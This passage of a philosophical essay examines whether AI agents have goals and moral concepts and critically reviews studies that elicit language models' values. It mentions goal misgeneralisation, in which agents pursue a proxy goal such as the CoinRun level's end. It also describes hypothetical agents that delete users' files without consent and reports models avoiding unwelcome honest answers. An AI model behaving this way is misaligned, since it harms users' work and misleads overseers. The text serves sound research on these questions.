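In the earlier example of archiving, compressing the files earned nothing, moving them earned 10 points, and γ was 0.9. Suppose all estimates start at 0 and each correction removes the whole error. On the first attempt, the error is 0 for compressing and 10 for moving. On the second, the error for compressing is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The estimate for compressing rises to 9 because compressing leads to moving the files, which earns points. Butlin holds that a system has goals, and is an agent, only if learning has shaped its outputs through this kind of sensitivity to their later effects.

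In Butlin's account, whether a system has goals depends on its training history. An agent still has goals after engineers freeze its weights. A second network that learned to copy the agent's choices from labelled examples has none, even if it behaves identically, because its own training never responded to the choices' consequences. Butlin concludes that pretraining alone does not produce an agent, since a language model's guesses during pretraining don't change the text it sees next. Reinforcement learning on whole tasks does meet his condition. A coding agent may therefore have learned most of its moral vocabulary during pretraining, which produces functions but not goals, and acquired its goals later, during reinforcement learning.

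Butlin, though, uses "goal" to mean a standard of success that comes from the agent's history, and he distinguishes this from having a goal in mind. The protective, folder and audit agents all learned from the same reward, so on his account they have the same goal, although they would treat a thesis in the downloads folder differently. We need a finer-grained account to say what each agent's guiding state is about.

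### When several properties earned the same reward

The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished selection *of* a property from selection *for* it. In his example, a child's toy sorts balls by letting only small ones through its holes. If all the small balls are green, the toy selects green balls, but it selects them for their size, because colour doesn't affect whether a ball gets through.

This can decide between the three agents' candidate contents, though the evidence is in the training set-up, not the network. Suppose the designers subtracted points whenever the user later looked for a file and could not find it. Her wanting the file then caused the penalty, and the file's location was incidental. All three agents would then have a state whose function is to protect files the user wants. When the folder agent deletes a thesis from the downloads folder, it fails by its own standard, like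 the frog that catches dirt. If a script had instead checked whether files were missing from "Documents", the state's function would be to protect that folder.

Candidate functions tie again when the causes form a chain. If the user complains about a lost thesis, a reviewer reads the complaint and marks the agent down, and the mark lowers the reward, then every link helps explain why training preserved the weights it did. The state's function could be to protect wanted files, to avoid complaints, to satisfy the reviewer or to keep the reward high. For the same reason, philosophers have argued for decades over whether the frog's state is about flies, food or small dark things. Designers would like the answer given by the earliest link in the chain, but their preference is not a reason to think it is correct.

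Experimenters have produced cases in which the candidates differ. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned the reward, and in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully. This failure became less common when they placed the coin randomly in a small share of the training levels. Shah and colleagues (2022) described further cases of what both groups call goal misgeneralisation. In one, a language model saw worked examples in which someone asked for the values of unknown quantities before doing a sum. When given a sum with no unknowns, the model still asked a needless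 question.

Since the coin caused the reward, a teleosemanticist can say that the state driving the CoinRun agent to the right has the function of reaching the coin and is malfunctioning. That is a reasonable assessment of the training, but anyone predicting where the agent will run should expect it to head for the end of the level. Similarly, a user who keeps her thesis in the downloads folder needs to know what the folder agent will do with it, and being told that the agent's state is about files she wants would not help her predict that.

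In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) imagines that two companies fine-tune copies of the same model, one to be non-sexist and the other to be socialist, and happen to end up with identical parameters. He thinks it absurd that the models' identical outputs would mean different things. His target is the view that outside causes alone fix what a model's words mean, but the example is awkward for any theory that relies on training history.

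A defender of teleosemantics can accept that identical networks may differ in content. Two identical pieces of metal can differ in function if a locksmith made one as a key and a jeweller made the other as a pendant. Butlin likewise accepts that a perfect replica of a human being, formed by chance in a swamp, would not at first be an agent. This reply is consistent, but a difference in content between identical networks cannot explain any difference in what they do. Explaining what the disk-cleaning agent does was much of the reason for asking about its concepts.

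Shea limits his theory to simpler representations and sets beliefs and desires aside as harder cases. A normative judgement can enter into reasoning and settle a choice, so it looks more like a belief or desire than like the state that triggers a frog's tongue strike.

### The attitudes that make best sense of behaviour

Interpretationists such as David Lewis, Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold, in different ways, that an agent has the beliefs and desires that belong to the best overall interpretation of how it acts and would act. Two identical networks in the same surroundings would act alike, so Søgaard's copies pose no problem for this view. The CoinRun agent is also easy to describe as wanting to reach the end of the level.

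The three disk-cleaning agents have identical records but different dispositions, so an interpretation should fit what each agent *would* do. Even then, different combinations of beliefs and desires can explain the same behavior. Suppose an agent deletes the thesis from the downloads folder. It may care only about "Documents", or it may care about every file the user wants but believe that people don't keep such files among their downloads. To test this, the engineer can tell it that the file is a thesis. If it then archives the file, the second interpretation is better, and if it still deletes the file, the first is. She can rarely run enough such tests to rule out all but one interpretation.

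Some of the remaining interpretations are bizarre. Suppose an agent has always protected files that people want, and nobody can yet test what it would do after 2040. Its behaviour then fits the hypothesis that it wants to protect those files until 2040 and destroy them afterwards. Lewis answered that some contents are more natural than others, and that the best interpretation avoids gerrymandered ones. Interpretationists also apply a principle of charity, which favours attitudes it would be reasonable for the agent to have. This works well when one person interprets another, because they have similar needs and upbringings. A trained network has no such needs or upbringing, so charity could lead an interpreter to conclude that the folder agent respects people's work when a cruder description would predict its behaviour better.

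It is also unclear what the interpreter should interpret. The same language model can behave as a cautious assistant in one conversation and a reckless one in the next, depending on the role its instructions describe. A single set of desires ascribed to the whole network may fit neither conversation well. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine both internal representations and dispositions to act, and argue that language models satisfy key conditions of four kinds of theory of representation: informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic. This supports the claim that the models represent things, but having desires or intentions also requires suitable dispositions to act.

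An agent can want to protect files without judging that destroying them is wrong. To attribute the judgement, an interpreter would look for a wider pattern. The agent might treat deletion as ruled out even when it would save time, object when another agent deletes a colleague's files, and accept "she gave permission" as an excuse but not "nobody noticed". Under interpretationism, such an agent can have normative concepts, as long as an interpretation that includes them makes better sense of the agent than one that doesn't.

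### Words with borrowed meanings

Unlike the frog and the CoinRun agent, a coding agent built on a language model uses words that already have meanings. When it writes "I ought not to delete these files", the word "ought" might mean what it means in English simply because the agent is using English.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, defends this view of language models in general. He agrees with critics that predicting the next word gives a model no function that concerns the world, since a model could learn to continue texts very well in an invented language whose words referred to nothing. But he thinks we should judge a model's outputs by theories of linguistic meaning, because speakers can follow a convention without having the thoughts that first established it.

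One such theory comes from Gareth Evans, who divided the users of a name into producers and consumers. Producers can recognise the person named and add new information about them. Consumers take that information from others. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and we still use it to refer to him. Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every name they use. They are fully entitled to use the name, but they depend on people who have dealings with whatever it names.

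Deference explains reference more easily for names than for "wrong". A consumer of a name, who uses it by deferring to others, relies on producers who know its bearer, as Aristotle's students knew Aristotle. If the agent is a consumer of "wrong", that word needs producers too, but nobody has met wrongness in that way. The best candidates are perhaps people who suffer wrongs, make accusations and accept or reject excuses. These people disagree, and they show no sign of converging on a single object. Deference can therefore give the agent our word, along with any uncertainty about what it refers to.

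The other theory Grindrod uses is Ruth Millikan's, in which a word survives because it does something useful for both speakers and hearers, and each new use inherits that function from earlier ones. An ant that happens to trace a sentence in the sand has not used it, because the sentence's function played no part in producing the marks. The same is true of a simple program that picks each word by looking only at the one before. Grindrod argues that a large model reproduces a word because training made it sensitive to the purposes people use that word for. In Millikan's theory, statements have the function of producing beliefs, while commands have the function of producing compliance. "Deleting the files is wrong" has the grammar of a statement, but people seem to repeat such sentences partly because doing so gets others to refrain from the act. Grindrod deliberately leaves expressivist theories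 of meaning aside, so his argument doesn't settle which function "wrong" has.

Some theories explain a word's meaning by its role in inference. On these theories, a model that reliably infers "deletion is not permitted" from "deletion is forbidden" has grasped part of what "forbidden" means. Søgaard calls this inferential semantics and distinguishes it from referential semantics, which relates words to things. He argues that language models have both, and that reference has internal as well as external causes. His evidence for internal causes is that models trained on different languages arrange their words in such similar patterns that researchers can match the vocabularies without a dictionary. Patterns in a language model also match patterns in image models and in recordings of brain activity.

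He thinks colour words get their reference mainly from such patterns, and proper names mainly from chains of communication. "Wrong" fits neither model well. Matching the English word to its Danish counterpart would show that two communities use their words similarly, but it would not connect either word to a property. For colours, we have independent measurements of what people see, but we have no independent measurement of wrongness.

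Some philosophers reject the whole approach. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meanings only when they are produced with certain intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain how even a model's novel text could inherit its meaning from the human text it learned from, as a photocopy inherits its meaning from the original, though they also raise a challenge to this account. At the other extreme, Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) contend that a language model already grasps morality "in concept" before anyone tries to align it with particular values.

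Even if the optimists are right about words, what the agent's word "wrong" means may differ from the content of the state that guides its behavior. The folder agent might write "deleting this would be wrong" while a state that tracks folder names determines what it deletes. Grindrod says it would be odd if fine-tuning determined whether a model's words have meaning, since it contributes relatively little to the model's fluency. That is a reasonable point about fluency, but fine-tuning may contribute a great deal to what an agent deletes. The content of the guiding state may therefore depend on fine-tuning even if the meaning of the agent's words does not.

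### Two agents that both say "wrong"

The theories so far allow training to determine content, at least in part. That creates a difficulty when two agents have different training. Suppose two companies train agents from scratch, without any human text, and both sets of agents develop a signal they use to rule out options and to object to what other agents do. We translate the signal as "wrong". The first company's reward penalised destroying files without their owner's consent. The second company's reward penalised any loss in the total useful work on the system. On a shared server, deleting one user's old drafts would let three of her colleagues finish their projects. The first company's agent signals that deleting them is wrong, and the second company's agent signals that it is not.

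Philosophers know this situation from a thought experiment that Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised against moral naturalism, the view that moral properties are natural properties that science could study. Many naturalists had adopted a causal theory in which "right" refers to whatever property causally regulates people's use of the word. They modeled it on how "water" refers. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the stuff in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Its inhabitants use "water" to refer to XYZ, so a visitor from Earth who said "water is H₂O" would not be contradicting them.

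In Horgan and Timmons's Moral Twin Earth thought experiment, people use "right" and "wrong" much as we do, to guide and criticise conduct, but a different property regulates their use of the words. For example, our use might track consequences while theirs tracks duties. If causes fix reference, an Earthling who says "giving to charity is obligatory" and a Twin Earthling who says "giving to charity is not obligatory" can both be telling the truth, because they are talking about different properties. But most people think the two disagree, so Horgan and Timmons conclude that this naturalist theory of moral words is wrong.

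The causal theory implies that both agents in the server case are correct. Deleting the drafts violates consent, and it doesn't reduce the total amount of useful work. But the drafts can't be both deleted and kept, and an administrator who has to decide between the agents would not be satisfied to hear that they are talking about different things.

### Replies for the naturalist

One reply is that the speakers disagree about how to use the word, which David Plunkett and Tim Sundell call a metalinguistic dispute. Janice Dowell instead doubts that ordinary speakers are good judges of whether words in two hypothetical languages share a meaning, which would make their verdict weak evidence.

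In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow argue that two people can disagree even when they mean different things by the same word. They defend a naturalism in which "obligatory" refers to whatever best fits the role that a community's shared moral outlook gives the word. In one of their examples, a man from another world says it is fine to torture conscious beings for fun, but by "conscious" he means "able to speak". He and his critic have misunderstood each other, but they still disagree, because many conscious beings can speak. If he had been talking about puppies and had meant "play with" by "torture", the dispute would have been merely verbal.

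They explain Moral Twin Earth in the same way. The Earthling thinks there are especially weighty reasons, apart from self-interest, to give to charity, and the Twin Earthling thinks there are not. Those beliefs conflict, whatever each community means by "obligatory". On this view, the consent agent and the benefit agent disagree if each takes its own standard to supply the weightiest reasons. If neither represents reasons at all, they have no such disagreement. An expressivist can still say that they disagree, because one agent's plan for the shared server rules out deletion and the other's permits it.

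In *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, Sinhababu removes disagreement from the argument. In the example, you are an astronaut who wakes up in an alien hospital after a crash. A nurse says you come from one of two planets. Treating people as ends in themselves regulates moral concepts on D-Earth, while total happiness regulates them on C-Earth. She asks whether it is right to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that will kill five others, and you answer that it is wrong. She then tells you that you come from C-Earth and that the crash must have scrambled your moral judgement.

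If the causal theory were correct, this news should settle the matter in favour of pushing him, but Sinhababu thinks it plainly doesn't. By contrast, if you learned that XYZ regulated your community's use of "water", and that brain damage had confused your beliefs about chemistry, you would accept that water is XYZ. In a starker version of his own case, Sinhababu replaces C-Earth with a planet where the property regulating "right" makes the word apply to killing strangers. In a companion case, racism, sexism and deference to the rich turn out to be the strongest influences on moral concepts across all of history, so the causal theory implies that they are right.

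Sinhababu's cases avoid Dowell's doubt because they concern only what is right, not whether two languages share a meaning. He extends them to the theory Dowell takes from Millikan. Learning what function has kept a moral word in use wouldn't settle what is right either, since that function might have been to maintain an oppressive hierarchy. Other naturalists, including David Merli and David Copp, separate moral judgements from judgements about what to do all things considered. On their view, the astronaut could concede that pushing is morally right and still refuse to do it. Sinhababu replies that the nurse's news gives the astronaut no reason to concede even that.

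Similarly, suppose the coding agent reads the records of its own training and learns that the reward tracked what reviewers marked down. It had been using "wrong" to condemn the destruction of people's work. If "wrong" worked like "water", the agent should conclude that destroying work is wrong only when reviewers would mark it down. An agent with our concept would instead conclude that its training had used a poor measure. The agent's response is some evidence about its concept, provided it shows in what the agent does, since a language model could produce the right sentence merely because people would say it.

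Sinhababu's argument is persuasive against any theory on which training history alone determines what an agent's "wrong" applies to. Teleosemantics could still explain what simpler states represent, such as a detector for the user's files. Deferential theories could also still explain what a language model's words mean, but only if human words get their meaning in a way that avoids the same objection.

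### An alternative "ought"

Elliott and Isserow's reply assumes that the two communities share some concept of what one ought to do all things considered. The same objection can be raised about that concept. Two agents might each have a concept that settles what to do, with the same connection to choice, and yet apply their concepts to different actions.

Matti Eklund's *Normative Concepts* distinguishes several uses of "normative", including a broad one that covers all evaluative and deontic concepts and a narrow one that includes RIGHT but leaves out evaluative concepts. His book *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) asks whether there could be an alternative to OUGHT, call it OUGHT\*, that plays the same role in guiding action but applies to different actions. Suppose OUGHT forbids deleting the drafts without consent, and OUGHT\* permits it whenever total work increases. If the consent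 agent acts on OUGHT and the benefit agent acts on OUGHT\*, neither makes a mistake by the standard of its own concept.

The question of which of the two concepts an agent ought to use already contains one of them. It may be that the agent ought to use OUGHT and ought\* to use OUGHT\*. Rephrasing the question with "better" or "more reasonable" does not help, because those words could have alternatives too. Someone who believes that reality itself favours some ways of acting seems to need a further question that uses neither concept, and it is hard to say what that question would be.

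A realist can avoid the problem by holding that role determines reference, so that any two concepts with the same role in settling what to do pick out the same property. Wedgwood's account of OUGHT by its role in reasoning fits this view. There would then be no OUGHT\*, and the two agents would be thinking about the same thing, so at least one would be mistaken about the drafts. This restores their disagreement, but the realist still owes a substantial explanation of how a role in guiding choice picks out one property over all the others, when every such agent's concept has that role whatever it applies to.

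Another response is that once we know what each concept applies to, no factual question remains. We still have to decide what to do, and we do that by forming an intention, much as Gibbard describes. Shamik Dasgupta claims that the choice among ethical concepts has no correct answer. If he is right, the engineer cannot show that the benefit agent has chosen the wrong concept, even with perfect knowledge of its training, its inner states and the world, but she can still deny it access to the drafts.

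The two diagnoses also suggest different remedies. If the benefit agent has the concept OUGHT and a false belief about consent, arguments and examples might correct that belief, as they sometimes do in people. If it has OUGHT\*, it may accept everything we say about what people ought to do, treat this as information about our concept, and still delete the drafts. The engineer would then have to change which concept guides the agent, which can't be done by telling it more about ours.

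## Reading an agent's values from its choices

Before an engineer can change the standard that guides an agent, she has to find out what that standard is. One way is to give the agent many choices and look for values that would explain what it picks. Economists have long studied people this way. Language models are convenient subjects because they will answer hundreds of thousands of questions at little cost.

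### From paired questions to a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied the method to language models on a large scale. It has five steps.

1. The experimenters write a list of outcomes, each a short sentence. Theirs had 500, including "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%".
2. They show the agent two outcomes, labelled A and B, ask which it would prefer, and tell it to answer with one letter. The choice is forced, because the agent may not decline or call it a tie.
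3. They ask again with the outcomes swapped, because some models favour one letter. They also repeat each version, usually ten times, because the answers vary.
4. They count how often the agent picks each outcome. If it picks archiving the user's files over leaving them in 17 answers out of 20, the estimated probability is 85%.
5. They fit a statistical model to most of the pairs and check whether it predicts the choices in the rest.

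A list of 500 outcomes contains 124,750 pairs, so the experimenters ask about only some of them. They focus on pairs that look close on the evidence so far and on outcomes they have rarely compared.

The utility theorem gives each outcome one fixed number, which does not allow for an agent that sometimes changes its answer. Random-utility models do. In the version that Mazeika and colleagues use, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the utility of an outcome x varies from one answer to the next. It follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The agent picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment, so

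P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Suppose the fit gives archiving a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.09, and leaving the files a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.16. The means differ by 0.6 and the variances sum to 0.25, which has a square root of 0.5, so the agent should choose archiving with probability Φ(0.6/0.5) = Φ(1.2), or about 88%. If deleting the files has a mean of −0.1 and a variance of 0.16, the agent should choose archiving over deletion with probability Φ(2.2), or about 99%, even if nobody has asked it about that pair. The held-out pairs test predictions like this one.

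An agent can fail the test because it has to choose the outcome with the higher mean more than half the time. No set of means fits an agent that prefers archiving to leaving, leaving to deleting, and deleting to archiving. But the test is coarse, because Mazeika and colleagues count a prediction as correct if the agent chose the predicted outcome more often than the other one. A prediction that the agent will choose archiving 88% of the time counts as correct whether the agent chose it 11 times out of 20 or every time.

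### Choices that become more orderly with scale

The main text of *Utility Engineering* reports on 18 open and five proprietary models, though an appendix lists 33. They range from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and all date from 2024 or earlier. Mazeika and colleagues compared each model's choices with its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

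More capable models picked the same outcome more consistently across repetitions and orderings. Mazeika and colleagues use this consistency as a proxy for completeness, but it is a loose proxy. The completeness axiom allows indifference, and an indifferent agent may well pick each outcome half the time.

To test transitivity, they drew three outcomes at random and estimated the probability that the model's preferences among them formed a cycle. An agent that chose between each pair by coin toss would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. For the largest models, the probability was below 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices better for larger models.

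Mazeika and colleagues found that the utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its outcomes in larger models, even when the model had to judge the odds itself, as with an election. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

They also looked for utilities in the networks' activations. They recorded these as a model read a single outcome, then trained a linear probe (a weighted sum of the activations) to predict the mean and variance of that outcome's utility. In larger models, the probe's predictions of the model's choices came close to those of the original fit. The activations therefore contain information about which outcomes the model will choose, though a probe can pick up information that the network never uses.

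Finally, Mazeika and colleagues tried to change the utilities of Llama 3.1 8B. For each question, a larger model simulated six citizens, with profiles drawn from US census data, who voted on which of two outcomes was better. The researchers then trained the small model to answer "A" or "B" with probabilities that matched the votes. Its agreement with the majority on unseen questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

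This shows that training can change a model's answers to such questions, but it is weaker evidence that training changed the model's values. The training and test questions had the same format and used the same pool of 373 outcomes. On open questions, the model chose the option with its highest fitted utility only 36.6% of the time before the training and 30.0% after.

### Testing whether the values extend

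A utility function that fits one set of choices may still predict new ones poorly. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, test this by making an outcome gradually better. If an agent prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. For the disk-cleaning agent, the outcome might be that the user gets her archived files back, and seven versions could range from a year's wait to no wait. The agent should choose each version over a fixed alternative, such as the user receiving a faster laptop, at least as often as it chose the version before.

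Ajayi and colleagues call such a series a ladder. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ladders around outcomes from the earlier study, with the original sentence in the middle, and human reviewers picked out 35 for revision. GPT-5.5 then audited 146 of the ladders by comparing the seven versions in pairs, ranking them all at once, and judging whether each step changed only the intended property. They kept 100 ladders. The last check was lenient because they did not exclude ladders for inconclusive results. Only nine ladders passed it outright, and 115 were inconclusive.

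Each model compared every version on a ladder with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair, half in each order. For each ladder and statement, this gives a curve of seven win rates,

p₁, p₂, …, p₇,

and the curve passes the main test if no win rate is lower than the one before it. With 100 ladders and 30 statements, each model produces 3,000 curves. On average, 59.5% of them passed. The table gives results for five models with reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering) switched off and on.

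| Model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Rising trend, reasoning off | Rising trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |

Reasoning greatly raised the share of passing curves in all three GPT-5.4 models but lowered it in GLM-4.5 Hybrid. Model size had no consistent effect. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 in both conditions, and Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model from 2024, scored 60.0%.

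### How much a small dip matters

The main test is strict because a curve fails if it falls at any step, however steeply it rises elsewhere. For example, a curve fails if one version of an outcome wins 10 comparisons out of 20 and the next, better version wins 9. A curve has six steps, so if each step independently has a 92% chance of not falling, only about 61% of curves (0.92⁶) will pass. An average pass rate of 59.5% is therefore compatible with curves that rise or stay level at more than nine steps out of ten.

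Ajayi and colleagues anticipate this objection and report two less strict measures. The first, isotonic R², measures how closely the observed curve matches the best-fitting curve without reversals. It averaged 0.932, where 1 is a perfect match. It uses whichever fits better, a rising curve or a falling one, so a high value does not show that the choices move in the right direction. The second, in the right-hand columns of the table, is a statistical test for a rising trend, which 77.2% of curves passed on average. That figure may be too high because the test treats ten repetitions of a question as ten separate observations. The experimenters removed most of the randomness from the models' answers, so the ten may amount to little more than one observation.

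The third measure is prediction. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a model that predicts choices from an outcome's position on the ladder and the statement it faces, and tested it on held-out pairs. Their score was the chance that a randomly chosen comparison the ladder outcome won had a higher predicted probability of winning than a randomly chosen one it lost. The average was 91.8%, compared with 66.4% when they shuffled the positions. Improving an outcome therefore affects what AI models choose, and the effect carries over to new pairs.

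They conclude that models respond to improvements but lack the ordering that coherence requires. Their best evidence is that the same models ranked the versions correctly 97.3% of the time when comparing them directly. A model may thus prefer the fifth version to the fourth, yet choose the fourth more often against some third outcome. This is a real inconsistency if the fourth version usually beats that outcome and the fifth usually loses to it, because the preferences then form a cycle. There is no cycle if the model chooses the fourth version over that outcome 95% of the time and the fifth 90% of the time.

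Thurstone's model allows such drops. Suppose a comparison statement has a mean utility of 0. A version with a mean of 1.0 beats it 98% of the time if their combined variance is 0.25. A better version with a mean of 1.1 beats it only 84% of the time if its utility varies more and the combined variance is 1.21. The low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering* is therefore compatible with the frequent dips on the ladders, and the number of dips that crossed 50% would be better evidence about coherence than the share of curves without dips.

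The strict test also wrongly passes flat curves. An agent that never picks the ladder outcome, however good it becomes, has seven win rates of zero and gets a perfect score. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest share of passing curves but the lowest share with a rising trend, and its average curve was notably flat. In the GPT-5.4 models, reasoning raised the share of passing curves and lowered the share with a rising trend. Some of the apparent gain in coherence may therefore come from choices that respond less to the ladder.

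Ajayi and colleagues also suggest that coherence is lowest on topics with real disagreement in the training text, such as religion and personal freedom, and highest on questions of life and death. This is plausible, but their evidence is one ladder on religion, three on personal freedom and four on life and species.

### When the question changes the answer

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their results depended on wording. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, changed the labels, and put the question inside a long software log. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities were highly correlated across these versions. But every version forced a choice between two outcomes, and changing the type of answer can affect the results more.

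In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models 180 questions from opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data. In another experiment, models judged pairs of job application letters that expressed opposite cultural values. Asking for reasons before the rating changed the results significantly on three of six cultural dimensions. Telling the model that it was a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach did so too.

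Khan and colleagues also revisited the most widely discussed result in *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but when the scale had five points and a neutral midpoint, it chose the midpoint for every pair. They conclude that such answers result largely from how the experimenter asks the question.

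GPT-4o could still have such a preference despite its neutral answers. Developers train models to say that all lives have equal value, and a model could say so while a bias affects its other choices. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings rather than calculating exchange rates. But if the forced answers only broke ties, a small difference in the number of lives should have overridden them.

The way Mazeika and colleagues calculate exchange rates may explain part of the ten-to-one figure. For each country they fit a curve

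U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of lives saved, a measures how much the number matters, and b is higher for favoured countries. If two countries have the same a and their values of b differ by d, one life in the favoured country is worth e^(d/a) lives in the other. With d = 0.46, the rate is 1.6 when a is 1, and 10 when a is 0.2. A modest bias combined with weak sensitivity to numbers therefore looks like an extreme bias. An agent that barely distinguishes between saving ten people and saving a hundred has a defect too, but it is a different one.

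Forced choice also makes indifference hard to recognise. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. In both orders, it chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues infer that models express indifference by always giving the same letter, and they report that averaging over the two orders makes the utilities fit better. The example is persuasive, but the better fit is weak evidence, because averaging would also remove the effect of a habit of answering "A" that was unrelated to indifference.

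Asking a model for amounts may be less reliable than asking it to rank options. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numerical judgements about people's preferences over flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much someone would pay. No single utility function could reproduce the answers. Because these judgements were about a user's preferences, they do not show that the models' own preferences are incoherent, but they are a reason against asking a model to put numbers on its values.

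### Choices with consequences

Hypothetical choices have no consequences for the model, which does not receive a kayak when it says it would prefer one. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models from ten providers on choices that did have a consequence, because each model had to start on the task it chose. The models chose between long and short versions of the same task, between questions from the website Quora, and between pieces of professional work. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This supports the corresponding finding of Mazeika and colleagues with a better method. It does not contradict the ladder study, which measured something else.

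The models shared several preferences that nobody seems to have intended. They strongly avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, and they usually chose the short version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative. Nearly all of them most preferred the questions that Wang and colleagues had built from what models write when given free time. This may reflect a taste for certain subjects, or models may tend to pick whichever question leads to the text they were already most likely to produce.

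If a ranking expresses what an agent values, one might expect it to affect how hard the agent works. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the standard procedure on seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks framed as competitions, in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Other models compared the entries without knowing which outcome each was written for.

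The entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When urged to make an effort, the models wrote entries that won 76.8% of the time, so they could have done better. Zhou and Ackerman infer that the rankings are not desires that motivate the models the way similar preferences motivate animals.

Another explanation is that the models follow a rule of doing assigned work equally well whatever the work would fund. A civil servant may prefer one policy to another and still draft both with the same care. Another of Zhou and Ackerman's results fits this explanation if the rule has an exception for harmful causes. When winning would fund something harmful, the models' entries beat those written with no outcome at stake only 40.5% of the time. The models may therefore have a standard that affects their work but only separates harmful causes from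 acceptable ones, without ranking the acceptable ones. Zhou and Ackerman also describe work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted which charities they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

In all these studies the experimenters decided which choices the agent faced. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) instead identified values in real-world interactions with language models and organised them into a hierarchy. This approach avoids artificial questions and can reveal values that nobody thought to ask about. But users determine what comes up, so a value may appear often because many people ask for help with essays, while one that matters only when somebody asks the agent to wipe a colleague's disk may hardly appear. Conversations also include what a model says about values, which may not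 match what it does.

### Different rewards, the same choices

Better questions and more natural settings would not remove every uncertainty, because different values can lead to exactly the same choices. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a result of this kind for reinforcement learning. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential (it has no connection with the Φ in Thurstone's formula), and replace the reward r for moving from s to s′ with

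r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The choice of potentials doesn't change the best policy. Over a whole course of events, each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, so only the potential of the starting state remains. Every option in that state loses this same amount.

The earlier version of the disk example, with γ at 0.9 and a penalty for deletion, shows how much this can change. Suppose the potential is 8 in the starting state, 10 in the state where the files are compressed, and 0 in every final state.

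| Action | Original reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the files | 6 | 6 + 0 − 8 = −2 |
| Leave the files | 0 | 0 + 0 − 8 = −8 |
| Compress the files | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 8 = 1 |
| Move the compressed files | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |

The value of archiving has fallen from 9 to 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, that of deleting from 6 to −2, and that of leaving from 0 to −8. Each has fallen by 8, so the agent archives the files in both cases.

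Knoks and Slavkovik map "good" to positive reward and "right" to the actions of the best policy. On this mapping, the change of reward makes deletion bad instead of good and compression good instead of neutral, but the right actions stay the same. An observer watching an agent that acts on its reward without error can therefore learn which actions are right by that reward, but not which are good.

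Asking about whole courses of events recovers the ranking of archiving, deleting and leaving, but it doesn't show which step the agent values for its own sake. To test whether models value some outcomes as means to others, Mazeika and colleagues built 20 small scenarios in which one state makes another more or less likely. They found that larger models' utilities fitted a pattern in which all the reward comes at the end. The fit was much worse when they assumed unrealistic probabilities, such as that hard work makes promotion less likely. This is evidence that the utilities reflect how likely one state is to lead to another. But an agent that valued hard work for its own sake, by the same amount, would give the same answers.

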